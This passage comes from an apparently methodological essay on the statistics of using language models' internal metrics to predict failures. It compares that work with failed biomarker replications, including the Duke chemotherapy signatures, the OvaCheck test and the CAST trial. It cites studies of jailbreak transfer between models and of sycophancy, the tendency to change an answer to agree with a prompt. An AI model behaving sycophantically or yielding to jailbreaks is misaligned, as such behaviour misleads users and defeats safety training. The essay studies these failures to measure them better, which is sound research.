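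The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had not yet run a planned replication on a second model. It also weights every combination of settings equally, although experts may consider some much better than others, so the percentages are not the probability that two real analysts would disagree. Because Mahale's claims concern the location and size of circuits, the percentages also do not measure how often analysts would disagree about whether a metric predicts failure.

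Researchers could check how much a result depends on their analysis choices by running every combination of those choices. Five layers, three token positions, two measures of difficulty and two exclusion rules give 60 specifications for one metric. Because all 60 use the same data, 50 positive results would not be 50 independent confirmations. To test the whole set, researchers can shuffle the outcomes within each task many times, rerun all 60 analyses after each shuffle, and compare the median AUROC from the real data with the medians from the shuffled data.

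Readers can't assess choices that a paper leaves out. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research, and tested it on 20 projects by AI agents and 10 by humans. One AI-generated project reported a correlation of 0.66 from an analysis that used only a subset of the examples, but the rerun gave 0.72. When the evaluating agent could read only the report, or the code without running it, its agreement with human experts fell from above 80% to about 45% on average.

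### Exclusions that depend on the condition

Discarding unusable answers can bias a result if one condition produces more of them than another. Ferrara altered the activations of open-weight models and asked each model whether its computation had changed. In sham runs, Ferrara asked the same question without altering anything. In a test of three models, the software could not parse 11.1% of the answers in sham runs, 14.1% after a random change and 14.4% after the targeted change.

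Ferrara measured detection with d′, which is zero when a model reports a change equally often with and without a real change, and positive when it reports one more often after a real change. Dropping the unparseable answers gave a d′ of 0.022, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.046. Counting them as reports of no change gave −0.061, with an interval from −0.103 to −0.022. In a larger test with 11,216 usable pairs of runs, the two rules gave 0.004 and −0.122, respectively, and both intervals excluded zero. The sign of a statistically significant result depended on how Ferrara treated the unparseable answers. Ferrara concludes that neither sign is evidence about detection.

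Keeping every answer isn't always better. One very small model gave a usable answer in only about one trial in seven. Its d′ was zero when Ferrara dropped the unusable answers but 0.83 when Ferrara counted them as reports of no change, because the sham runs happened to contain more of them.

The same bias could hide a useful predictor of failure. Suppose a metric is high in 500 runs, of which 150 fail, and low in another 500, of which 100 fail. Half of the failed runs with a high metric produce garbled text that the grading software can't parse, and the researchers drop those 75 runs. The failure rate is then 75/425, or 18%, when the metric is high and 20% when it is low, so a high metric seems to go with slightly fewer failures. Counting the garbled answers as failures restores the correct rate of 30% for runs with a high metric.

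In this example, an unreadable answer is clearly a failure. If the software might also reject correct answers, researchers can calculate the result twice, counting every excluded run first as a failure and then as a success. Here the failure rate would be 30% or 15% for runs with a high metric, compared with 20% for runs with a low metric, so researchers could not tell the direction of the association without reading the 75 answers.

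## Correlations across a small number of models

Suppose researchers want to show that models with higher values of some internal metric fail more often. They test six models on 1,000 prompts each and correlate the models' average metric values with their failure rates. The sample size for this claim is six. Using more prompts makes each estimated failure rate more precise, so measurement error weakens the correlation less, but it adds no data about other models.

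### What a handful of models can show

Fisher's method gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation over n independent data points. It converts r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), and then converts the ends of the interval for z back into correlations. For r = 0.9 over six models, z is 1.47 and its standard error is 1/√3, or 0.58. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.34 to 2.60, which corresponds to correlations from 0.33 to 0.99. The metric might account for 11% of the variance in failure rates or for almost all of it. Someone who mistakenly entered the 6,000 prompts as n would get an interval from 0.895 to 0.905.

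The same approximation shows how many independent models a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at p < 0.05.

| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 7 |

Trying several metrics makes a small sample even less informative. If researchers test 20 independent metrics that are unrelated to failure, the chance that at least one has p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With six models, a correlation must be at least 0.81 to be significant, so any false positive will look like a strong correlation. We calculate that the strongest of the 20 correlations would be 0.85 or more about half the time.

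Across Messenger's 14 models, activation distance and compliance have a correlation of −0.546, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.83 to −0.02, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave Llama-2-13B different personas and compared its projection onto a refusal direction with the success rate of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). In an early layer, the correlation was 0.963 with p = 0.009. The paper lists n as 300, but that would give a far smaller p-value. Five data points would give 0.009, so the correlation seems to be between five persona averages, which makes its 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.00. Because all the personas are from one model, even a perfect correlation would not show that the projection can rank different models.

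One unusual model can determine the result. *MTI* (2026), which scores the temperament of AI agents from their behaviour, reports a correlation of −0.698 (p = 0.025) between two of its four scores over ten models. One of the ten was a base model, which has had no training to follow instructions. Without it, the correlation falls to −0.410 (p = 0.273), and the interval widens from [−0.92, −0.12] to [−0.84, 0.35], which includes zero. These scores don't come from activations, but a correlation using an internal metric measured on ten models would be just as sensitive to one unusual model. A simple check is to recompute the correlation with each model left out in turn and report the range.

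### Models that share an ancestor

Fisher's formula is valid only for independent data points, but many public models share a base model, training data or a developer. Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. Across 20 species of bat and 20 species of whale, flight correlates with small body size. But the species within each group inherited both traits from common ancestors, so the 40 species provide little more evidence than one comparison between a bat and a whale.

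The table gives an invented example with two families of three models.

| Family | Metric | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 10%, 13%, 10% |
| B | 7, 8, 9 | 30%, 33%, 30% |

Across all six models, r is 0.96 and the usual test gives p = 0.003, but within each family the correlation is exactly zero. The whole association comes from one difference between the two families, which could be due to anything their developers did differently. Biologists account for this by including the family tree in the regression or by comparing close relatives, and researchers can do the same with models whose history they know.

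Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how similarly related models respond to jailbreaks. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter base models that other researchers had trained from scratch, using 25 data mixtures and three random seeds per mixture. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, varying only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then ran 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every model and correlated the models' non-refusal rates across prompts, correcting for sampling noise.

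| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models from the same base are vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks. Sharing only the training data has little effect on which prompts work but a larger effect on the overall failure rate, which is the outcome in a correlation across models. The data mixture accounted for 49% of the variance in overall rates, the base model within a mixture for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%.

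We can estimate an effective sample size from these shares. The variance of the average rate is 0.49/25 + 0.32/75 + 0.19/150, or about 0.025, times the variance between single models. The 150 models therefore provide as much information about the average rate as about 40 independent models (1/0.025). Six models trained from one base would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent models, or 1 / (0.81 + 0.19/6). The shares are uncertain, since the interval for the data mixture alone runs from 12% to 70%. The loss in effective sample size is smaller for a correlation and depends on how strongly the metric is also inherited. If the metric's variance had the same three shares, the 150 models would be equivalent to about 57 independent ones.

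### Size, release date and capability

Models also differ in size, age and ability, and any of these could affect both the metric and the failure rate. Across the models in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), accuracy correlated at −0.73 with sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to agree with an opinion in the prompt. An internal metric that correlates at 0.8 with accuracy and has no other connection to sycophancy would still correlate at 0.8 × (−0.73), or about −0.58, with the sycophancy rate.

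Internal metrics can vary a lot with model size and family. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in 28 open-weight models as they answered multiple-choice questions. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of dimensions needed to describe a set of activations without losing much information. In larger models, it tended to peak earlier in the network and end at a lower value, and the Llama and Pythia families followed different patterns. If larger models also make fewer mistakes, a low final dimension will go with a low failure rate even if size is the only connection between them. A sample of 28 independent models would be nearly large enough to detect a correlation of 0.5, but several of these models belong to the same family, so they aren't independent.

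Size does not explain every difference between models. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Falcon3 models on a text about a specialised subject, using a fractal measure of the text's complexity as each model processes it. All the models with a value below 5.0 invented names instead of recalling the right ones, including Qwen2.5-32B, one of the larger models, which scored 4.42. The cutoff of 5.0 comes from two model families and one text, so it needs to be tested on others.

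With few models, statistical adjustment is hardly possible. Adjusting a correlation for k other variables changes the standard error of z to 1/√(n − 3 − k). With six models and two adjustment variables, such as size and release date, the standard error is 1. Even a partial correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to almost 1. With a third variable, the formula divides by zero and gives no standard error.

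*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) analyses many models' scores more carefully. It computes 189 correlations across models between measures of imagination and measures of hallucination. About nine of these would have p < 0.05 by chance, so the study controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It also recalculates each correlation after adjusting for general capability, using an outside ranking of models where one is available. Both kinds of score come from behaviour, but the same precautions would suit a search over internal metrics.

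Another option is to calculate correlations within each model instead of comparing models directly. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) plotted models' accuracy against the average length of their reasoning and found no consistent pattern. Some models check their work repeatedly, which lengthens their reasoning without necessarily making them less accurate, so the same length may mean different things in different models (a failure of measurement invariance). The study therefore calculated correlations within each model and checked which results recurred across models. However, a metric that predicts failures within every model may still be useless for ranking the models.

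### Why pairs of models are not independent

Some studies ask whether models that resemble each other internally also fail in similar ways. Each data point is a pair of models, so a few models produce many data points. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) plots 380 pairs from only 20 models in three families. Twenty models form 190 distinct pairs, or 380 if we count each direction separately. Every model appears in 19 of the 190 pairs, so one model with unusual activations shifts 19 points.

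Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, dealt with this problem directly in a study of 38 models and 703 pairs. Their metric comes from the models' text rather than their activations, but the statistics are the same for both. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared models by how well their answers compress together:

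distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

Here C is the length of a text after compression, and xy is one text followed by the other. If two answers compress to 100 bytes each and to 150 bytes together, their distance is 50/100, or 0.5. To remove the effect of which characters the models use, Tieman and Markou also shuffled the bytes in every answer, recalculated the distances, and kept only the part of each original distance that the distances between shuffled answers did not predict.

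The outcome was how much more often than chance two models gave the same wrong answer on each of ten benchmarks. After adjustment for similarity of meaning and both models' accuracy, the rank correlation between distance and shared errors averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, so models that write differently tend to share fewer errors.

To calculate intervals for single benchmarks, Tieman and Markou treated each pair's value as an overall average, plus an effect for each of the two models, plus a remainder. If the model effects have variance σ²_a, the remainders have variance σ²_e and there are M models, the variance of the average over all pairs is

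4σ²_a / M + σ²_e / (number of pairs)

The first term shrinks only when researchers add models. Model effects accounted for 58.6% of the variance in ranked distances. From that share, we calculate that the 703 pairs provide as much information about the average distance as about 32 independent observations. Treating all 703 as independent would therefore make the standard error almost five times too small.

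They therefore used a cluster bootstrap with 2,000 draws, resampling whole models and keeping all the pairs among them. In simulations with no true association, the intervals excluded zero in 3% of cases, slightly less than the intended 5%. On the real data, the intervals excluded zero on only four of the ten benchmarks.

The method of adjusting for capability also affected the result. Before the adjustment for similarity of meaning, the average correlation was −0.143 when Tieman and Markou adjusted for accuracy using ranks, −0.110 using a quadratic curve and −0.026 using a straight line. They argue that ranks fit the data best, but a researcher who had chosen the straight line in advance would have found almost no correlation.

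### A reversal among 150 image classifiers

Researchers trying to predict image classifiers' errors on new images could compare many more networks, because these were small enough to train in large numbers. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested a broad range of measures on a large collection of similar networks. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues replied in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that the scores used in such comparisons can obscure where a measure succeeds or fails, and argued for testing how well measures predict errors across different conditions.

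Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found an example of this in networks from a 2020 contest, which had 96 networks for one task and 54 for the other. Within each task, the networks fell into groups of equal depth, and those in the same group differed mainly in training settings such as batch size.

Martin and Mahoney compared two metrics that require only the weights. The first is the logarithm of the squared spectral norm, averaged over layers, which measures the scale of the weights. The second, which they call Alpha, measures the shape of the eigenvalue distribution, specifically how quickly large eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger. The eigenvalues here are the squared amounts by which a weight matrix stretches inputs in its main directions. Theory suggests that better networks should have lower values of both metrics.

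Kendall's τ summarises each group. It is the share of pairs of networks that two measurements rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table shows how the metrics varied with accuracy across the 54 networks of the second task.

| Metric | As accuracy rises within groups | Average τ within groups | As accuracy rises in all 54 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | Rises | 0.36 | Falls |
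| Alpha | Falls | −0.63 | Rises |

Both trends reverse when the groups are pooled, an example of Simpson's paradox. A developer choosing between networks of different depths would prefer a low spectral norm, while one tuning training settings at a fixed depth would do better to prefer a high one. In the first task, the trends within groups went in the same directions, but pooling did not reverse them.

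Individual groups can be very small. One in the second task seems to have only six networks, one for each combination of three dropout rates and two weight-decay settings. Alpha accounted for 64% of the variance in accuracy in that group, so r is −0.8, with an interval from −0.98 to 0.03. The consistency across groups is better evidence, since τ was negative for Alpha in all ten. If each sign were random and independent, all ten would agree once in 512 times.

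The reversal disappears with AlphaHat, which multiplies the two metrics in each layer and averages the results. Martin and Mahoney suggest that this explains AlphaHat's earlier success with a wide range of models. But in the groups of the first task, AlphaHat's τ averaged only 0.11 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.70, so combining the metrics does not reliably solve the problem.

### Predicting how 270 small transformers generalise

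Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a stronger design in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, training 270 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string was properly nested, such as "(())", and so had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while every invalid string had unequal numbers. A network could therefore classify the training data perfectly by either counting parentheses or checking their nesting. The researchers tested which rule each network had learned by using strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but incorrect nesting.

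The networks varied in depth, width and weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights. For each of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks with different random starting weights and data orders. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

The internal metric was whether the network had a "hierarchical head". An attention head is a component that determines how much a network draws on each token. A head is hierarchical if its attention separates the positions where closing parentheses have outnumbered opening ones from the positions where they have not, in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. Of all the networks that did so, 68% had such a head.

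Li and colleagues then compared three predictors on networks held out from fitting. The table gives the AUROC for identifying networks that follow the nesting rule.

| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Held-out depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

For a new network trained with familiar settings, the settings alone are the best predictor, so internal measurements aren't needed. In the second column, the baseline's fall to 0.54 is almost inevitable. All 30 networks in each held-out group have the same depth and weight decay, so the baseline can rank them only by width, which had no detectable effect on the rule they learned. The 0.73 is the important figure because it shows that the head distinguishes between networks with the same depth and weight decay.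 Li and colleagues did not test a combined predictor, so the size of the gain over settings alone is unknown.

The study also tested whether the heads implement the rule, by forcing all attention to be uniform. Some hierarchical heads always attend most to the positions where closing parentheses are ahead. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less often after the change, as expected if the heads support it. Other hierarchical heads switch between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ends. Networks with these heads followed the rule more often after the change, so the heads seem to suppress the rule that their presence predicts. Removing one head at a time gave similar but weaker results. A developer could use either kind of head to predict behaviour, but removing the second kind to prevent the behaviour would probably increase it.

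When attention was uniform, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, and the size of a network's drop was only weakly correlated with its change in accuracy on unfamiliar strings (0.24). An intervention that seems harmless in ordinary tests can therefore have a large effect elsewhere.

A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. They shared the same architecture and training settings and differed essentially only in random seed, so size, age and training data could not confound the comparison. The presence of an attention head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does" in "My dog does like the ravens", predicted which models would form questions correctly from unfamiliar sentence structures, with an AUROC of 0.76. But removing these heads made almost no difference to the models' behaviour.

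Training such populations takes little compute only when the models are small. The parentheses networks have at most 153,000 parameters, and training all of them took about 25 hours on H100 chips. Researchers cannot train hundreds of frontier models for a test like this, but the 75 base models that Chang and colleagues used are public, with three trained separately on each data mixture. Researchers could use them to test whether a metric predicts failure rates, both between mixtures and among models trained on the same mixture.

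## What biomarker research learned from failed replications

A biomarker is a measurement from blood, tissue or a medical image that doctors use to estimate a person's risk of disease, the likely course of an illness or the chance that a treatment will work. Blood cholesterol, for example, is a biomarker for heart disease. With both biomarkers and a model's internal metrics, researchers measure something inside a complex system, find that it is associated with an outcome, and propose using it to predict that outcome in new cases. Medical researchers have made such proposals for decades, and many failed when other researchers repeated the work.

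### Famous results that shrank

Ioannidis and Panagiotou (2011), in *Comparison of Effect Sizes Associated With Biomarkers Reported in Highly Cited Individual Articles*, searched 24 major journals for biomarker articles with more than 400 citations. They found 35 with a corresponding meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies of the same association. They compared the relative risk in each article with those in the meta-analysis and the largest single study. A relative risk of 2 means roughly that the outcome is twice as common in people with the marker.

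| Biomarker and outcome | Highly cited article | Largest study | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High homocysteine, vascular disease | 27.7 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| *BRCA1* mutation, colon cancer | 4.11 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| *H. pylori* infection, stomach cancer | 6.00 | 1.31 | 2.04 |
| Prothrombin gene variant, blood clots in veins | 2.76 | 3.45 | 3.17 |

The highly cited article reported a stronger effect than the largest study in 30 of the 35 cases, and than the meta-analysis in 29. Only 15 of the 35 associations were statistically significant in the largest study. The homocysteine estimate of 27.7 came from 150 people and had a 95% interval from 3.2 to 240, so readers could see from the start that it was imprecise. The prothrombin result shows that some famous associations hold up. Researchers adjusted for other biomarkers in only 7 of the 35 articles, so most of the articles provided little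 evidence of incremental value.

Articles with striking results attract more citations, so this sample probably overstates the inflation in biomarker research generally. But *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*, which compares psychiatry, neurology and four somatic diseases, finds inflation in first reports too. Among 256 significant first reports that a meta-analysis later confirmed, 59% overstated the effect by more than half. The best-known AUROC for a new kind of probe is probably too high for the same reason.

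### How many people a brain study needs

*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens et al., 2022) measured how strongly brain scans are associated with traits such as cognitive ability, using three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. The main analysis, of 3,928 children, calculated about 11 million correlations, each between one brain measurement and one trait. The median absolute correlation was 0.01, and only 1% were above 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in other participants was 0.16.

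A typical brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. With so few, a correlation must be at least 0.40 to be significant at p < 0.05, so any significant result exaggerates a true correlation of 0.06 more than sixfold. Marek and colleagues counted a result as replicated if it was significant, with the same sign, in a second sample of the same size. Results replicated about 5% of the time with fewer than 500 people per sample and 25% of the time with 1,964. Correcting for the number of tests made replication even less likely, because only the most inflated correlations passed the stricter threshold. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 in 80% of studies would take about 2,200 people without the correction and 9,500 with it.

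Other researchers replied that some studies need far fewer people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, accepted the result for single brain measurements but disputed it for models that combine many of them. Marek and colleagues had trained and scored these models on the same people, a circular method already known to cause problems in brain imaging. The average correlation was 0.46 in those people but 0.17 in new participants. When Spisak and colleagues shuffled the trait scores, so that there was nothing to predict, scoring without cross-validation still gave a correlation of about 0.5. Cross-validation removed this bias. Using cross-validation and a different model, they needed only 75 to 500 people to get replicable results for five of six traits. They used unusually good scans, and one of the six traits was age, included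 for reference.

Better measurements can also replace some participants. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) found that for scans of up to 20 minutes, prediction accuracy (the correlation between predicted and actual scores) depended mainly on the total scanning time across all participants. Beyond 20 minutes, adding people helped more than lengthening the scans. With 200 people and 14-minute scans, accuracy was 0.33. Making the scans about four times as long raised it to 0.40, while scanning 3.5 times as many people raised it to 0.45. Longer scans reduce the noise in each person's measurement, but they can't supply information about people who were never scanned. Running a model more times on each prompt has the same limit if the claim is about new prompts.

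Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) found in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that oversampling the youngest and oldest people, instead of drawing mostly from the middle of the age range, increased the standardised effect of age on brain volume by 60% and reduced the number of people needed for 80% replicability from about 200 to under 100. Researchers could similarly test a metric on prompts with very high and very low failure rates. This would make an association easier to detect, but the correlation would be higher than it is among ordinary prompts unless they reweighted the data. Following people over time helped in some of the paper's analyses and hurt in others, because changes within a person and differences between people can have different associations with the brain. Statistical models that assume these associations are equal average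 them, just as a pooled analysis of runs averages the associations within and between tasks.

### The protein-pattern test for ovarian cancer

A larger sample would not have prevented the next failure. In 2002 Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues reported in *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer* that a blood test could detect the disease. They recorded a spectrum of each blood sample with a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass. An algorithm searched the spectra of 50 women with ovarian cancer and 50 without it for a small set of peaks that separated the groups. The researchers did not identify the proteins behind the peaks. On 116 further samples, these peaks detected all 50 cancers and cleared 63 of the 66 women without cancer.

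In that test, 50 of the 53 women with a positive result had cancer, or 94%. But nearly half the samples came from cancer patients. If the test were equally accurate in a population where 1 woman in 2,500 has ovarian cancer, screening 100,000 women would find 40 cancers and produce about 4,500 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of positive results would be correct.

The accuracy itself was also doubtful. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, compared three sets of spectra that the same research group had made public. Peaks that separated cancer patients from healthy women in one set failed to do so in the others. In one set, even parts of the spectrum that contained only noise separated patients from healthy women. Noise should carry no information about cancer, so the laboratory had probably processed the two groups' samples differently.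 Another set showed signs of a major change in procedure partway through the experiment.

Batch effects are differences that come from when or how a laboratory processed its samples. Testing on held-out samples does not expose them if those samples went through the same process. OvaCheck, a commercial version of the test, never reached clinical use. The Institute of Medicine, a US health advisory body, included it as a case study in *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a review of tests based on many molecular measurements at once.

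### The Duke chemotherapy signatures

In 2006 researchers at Duke University reported that gene activity could predict which cancer patients would respond to a particular drug. They started with a standard panel of 60 laboratory-grown cancer cell lines and picked those most sensitive and most resistant to the drug. They then selected the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, trained a model on those genes and applied it to patients. Interpretability researchers follow similar steps when they build a direction from two contrasting sets of prompts and use it to predict failures on other prompts.

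Two statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center tried to reproduce the method because their colleagues wanted to use it. The published description was inadequate, so they had to infer what the Duke team had done from the data and figures. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) describes the errors they found.

For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke team reported a test set of 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients. The study that supplied the data listed 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. The training data had the labels reversed, which put a cell line named for its resistance to the drug in the sensitive group. Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct. One sample appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. The Duke team issued a correction, but the new list of 95 samples still contained 15 duplicates, six of them with conflicting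 labels.

For cisplatin, the published list of 45 genes did not separate sensitive cell lines from resistant ones. When Baggerly and Coombes used the genes one row down in the data table instead, the separation appeared and 41 of the genes matched the output of the Duke software. The software never produced the other four, and two of those were not on the arrays used for the measurements. These four included the DNA-repair genes that the Duke team had cited as biological support, so a plausible mechanism made a faulty result look more credible.

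A later study claimed to validate the method in breast cancer patients who had received one of two drug combinations. The laboratory had processed the two groups' samples at different times and on different scanners, so nobody could separate the effect of treatment from a batch effect. The study reported an AUROC of 0.943 for the best-performing drug, but Baggerly and Coombes's closest reconstruction gave 0.348, which is worse than chance.

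Similar mistakes are easy to make with internal metrics.

| Error in the Duke work | Possible equivalent with an internal metric |
|---|---|
| Reversed labels | Failure means 1 in the training file and 0 in the test file |
| Genes off by one row | Layers off by one because some software counts the embeddings as layer 0 |
| Duplicate samples with conflicting labels | Repeated prompts with different grades |
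| Treatment groups processed separately | Failures and successes recorded with different software versions |

By the time Baggerly and Coombes published their full analysis, Duke was already using the signatures to assign treatments in three clinical trials, which began in 2007 and 2008. According to the Institute of Medicine, the trials had enrolled 127 patients by July 2010. Its review found that the researchers had not fixed their models before evaluating them and had used different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumours. They had never tested the cisplatin signature on lung tumours before using it to choose treatments for lung cancer patients.

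Statistical criticism took years to have an effect. Baggerly and Coombes first published objections in 2007, and the Duke team replied that the method was sound. In July 2010 more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists raised the matter with the director of the National Cancer Institute. The trials ended between November 2010 and February 2011, and journals retracted the main papers.

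### Why association is weaker than classification

Even a real, replicable association may be too weak to sort individual cases. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2004) made this point in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance of a Diagnostic, Prognostic, or Screening Marker*. For a marker that is either positive or negative,

odds ratio = [TPR / (1 − TPR)] / [FPR / (1 − FPR)]

where TPR is the share of true cases that the marker catches and FPR is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. Epidemiologists would usually call an odds ratio of 3 a strong association. But a marker that catches 25% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of non-cases has an odds ratio of (0.25/0.75) / (0.10/0.90) = 3. To catch 80% of cases with the same false-positive rate, it would need an odds ratio of 36.

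Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 runs, and a metric flags 25 of the failures and 90 of the successes, which gives an odds ratio of 3. A flagged run is about twice as likely to fail as the average run, which is enough for a statistically significant result. But a developer who stopped every flagged run would discard more than three successful runs for each failure caught, and would still miss 75 failures.

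Differences between group averages can mislead in the same way. *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery* collects effect sizes from meta-analyses of autism research. The largest were 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, for tests of understanding other people's thoughts, while differences in brain anatomy were only about 0.13 to 0.21. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a test with a difference of 1.1 has an AUROC of 0.78 and catches 43% of cases at a 10% false-positive rate. Catching 80% at the same false-positive rate would require a difference of about 2.1 standard deviations.

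### Reforms and their effect

Biomarker researchers responded by separating the stages of evidence. Pepe, Etzioni and colleagues (2001) proposed five in *Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer*:

1. Search for candidate markers by comparing diseased and healthy tissue.
2. Develop a test and check that it separates people with the disease from people without it.
3. Apply the test to stored samples from before diagnosis, to see whether it detects the disease early.
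4. Screen people prospectively and record what the test finds and how many false alarms it causes.
5. Measure whether screening reduces deaths.

Success at one phase does not guarantee success at the next. A probe's AUROC on held-out prompts is closest to phase 2, since it does not measure whether using the probe would reduce failures.

The REMARK guidelines of 2005 set out what studies of tumour markers should report. Their 20-item checklist includes how researchers selected patients, measured the marker and chose cutoffs, as well as the marker's effect after adjustment for standard predictors. The checklist is meant to reveal analyses that a paper might otherwise leave out. *Structured reporting to improve transparency of analyses in prognostic marker studies* cites a meta-analysis of the protein TP53 in head and neck cancer, which found that selective reporting was a major obstacle to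 judging the marker.

After the Duke case, the Institute of Medicine recommended locking down a test, including its threshold, before validation. External validation then tests the locked version on patients whose data weren't used to develop it. This helps expose batch effects if the samples come from a different laboratory or procedure.

The evidence that guidelines changed practice is weak. Sekula, Mallett and colleagues (2017), in *Did the reporting of prognostic studies of tumour markers improve since the introduction of REMARK guideline?*, scored articles on ten REMARK items. The average score was 53% in an earlier set and about 58% in a later one, and articles that cited REMARK scored no higher than those that didn't. The first Duke paper also appeared a year after the guidelines. Voluntary checklists seem to have little effect unless journals or regulators enforce them.

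Few markers have entered routine use, but adoption is an ambiguous measure of progress. *Structured reporting* points out that many markers failed in meta-analyses, so doctors were right not to adopt them. Some tests did succeed. Six of the Institute of Medicine's eight case studies are commercial products based on many molecular measurements, including Oncotype DX and MammaPrint, which estimate the risk that breast cancer will return.

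### Surrogate endpoints

Doctors sometimes want to change a biomarker as well as measure it. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, so that the trial can finish sooner. For example, people who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so drugs that suppress those beats seemed likely to save lives.

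The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of death after a heart attack, would save lives. It enrolled heart attack survivors whose irregular beats had already responded to treatment, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the irregular beats.

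Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a surrogate must satisfy. It must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once we know the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment a patient received should not change our prediction of the outcome. This did not hold in CAST, where patients with few irregular heartbeats were more likely to die if they were taking one of the drugs.

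The same condition applies to an internal metric. Suppose half of a model's runs have a high score and fail 40% of the time, while the other half have a low score and fail 10% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 25%. A developer then alters the activations so that every run has a low score. If the score captures the intervention's whole effect, the failure rate will fall to 10%. If the intervention changes only the score, the rate will stay at 25%, and a low score will no longer indicate a safe run. The rate could even rise, just as disabling some predictive attention heads in the parentheses networks increased the behaviour they predicted.

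### Accurate probes and weak interventions in clinical triage

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction with correction in a medical task. Two language models read 400 patient messages and had to recognise the 144 that described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 of them. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982.

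The researchers then tried to make the models act on this information. In Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled medical concepts, they changed the concepts most associated with hazards. In Qwen, they fixed the values of 20 hazard-related features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many simpler features. They also pushed Qwen's activations along the direction from the average for missed hazards to the average for recognised ones. The table gives the strongest result for the two pushes.

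| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts suppressed, Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts suppressed, Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features fixed, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push at layer 22, Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Push at layer 23, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

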